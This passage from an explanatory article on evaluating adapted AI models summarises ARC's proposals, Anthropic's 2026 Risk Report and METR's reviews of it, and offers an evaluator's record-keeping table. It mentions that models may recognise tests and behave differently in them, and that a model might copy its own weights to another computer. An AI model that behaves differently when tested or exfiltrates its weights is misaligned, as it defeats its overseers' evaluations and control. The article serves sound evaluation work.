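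ARC believes that observers must watch training as it happens, because cryptography suggests that it could be infeasible to work out how a model operates from its finished weights alone. This is a further obstacle for few-shot systems, because most people who adapt a pretrained model receive only the weights. They would need the original developer to supply a record of pretraining, and would have to extend it whenever they fine-tuned the model.

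Barnes's proposal, imitative generalisation, would produce instructions that a person can read, so an evaluator could predict individual answers. The formula in ARC's plan would give the evaluator a failure rate instead, without requiring anyone to understand everything the model knows. Neither method is available for models in use today.

### How far evaluation of frontier models has come

Evaluators of the most capable models still rely on tests, monitoring and argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. It supports this with experience of earlier Claude models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the company trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with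 scale and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, in which case even 300 million clean trials would not show how it behaves in real use.

In October, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an outside assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"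 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low for the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

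### What an evaluator should record

Nobody can yet determine a large model's prior or calculate its failure rate, so an evaluator should at least record the information someone would need to make a forecast later. The table gives an example for an imaginary travel company that fine-tunes a language model to answer customers.

| Item | What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prior | Exact model version, what its developer discloses about training, any compression | Open model, version 2.1, instruction-tuned; pretraining text undisclosed; compressed to 4 bits before testing |
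| Adaptation data | Every example, its format and order, who chose it, learning rate and length of training | 400 past answers about refunds, which support staff selected; three passes; five more examples in the prompt |
| Seeds | Number of training runs and data samples, with the range of results | 20 runs, each on a fresh sample of 400 answers; harmful answers in 0% to 0.7% of trials |
| Shift tested | Where the test inputs came from, how they differ from the examples, number of trials | 3,000 questions about refunds, 3,000 on other subjects; English only |
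| Fallback behaviour | What the system does with unfamiliar inputs, and how often its alarms are right | Refers 62% of off-topic questions to staff; answers the rest as if they concerned refunds |

Compression belongs in the first row because it could change the rule a model follows. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that methods that shrink a model for use on phones or robots tend to give up some performance for simplicity, which could push the model towards a simpler and less well-aligned rule. A test of the full-sized model may therefore not apply to the compressed one.

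The entry for seeds should give the worst run as well as the average. Even if all 20 runs had been harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of harmful runs would be 14%. For a model that is prompted but not retrained, the equivalent is the range of results across different examples, example orders and prompt wordings.

Evaluators should name each way the test inputs differ from the examples and say whether the inputs fall inside or outside the range already covered, because "out-of-distribution" alone is too vague. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. A familiar fork from a new angle is barely a shift, but a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is a large one. If the training forks had three or five tines, the network is much more likely to get a fork with six tines wrong than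 one with four, because six is outside the range it was trained on. For a language model, the differences to report include the stakes of the decision. Good behaviour as a chatbot doesn't show how a model would respond to a persuasive request to copy its own weights to another computer.

To fill in the last row, the evaluator has to give the system inputs it should not be able to handle and record the output. A classifier may revert to the most common label, and a language model may give whatever answer its fine-tuning data paired with unfamiliar questions. If there is an alarm, such as CALD for tabular models, the record should include both its detection rate and its false alarm rate, because staff will soon start to ignore an alarm that goes off for half of all harmless batches.
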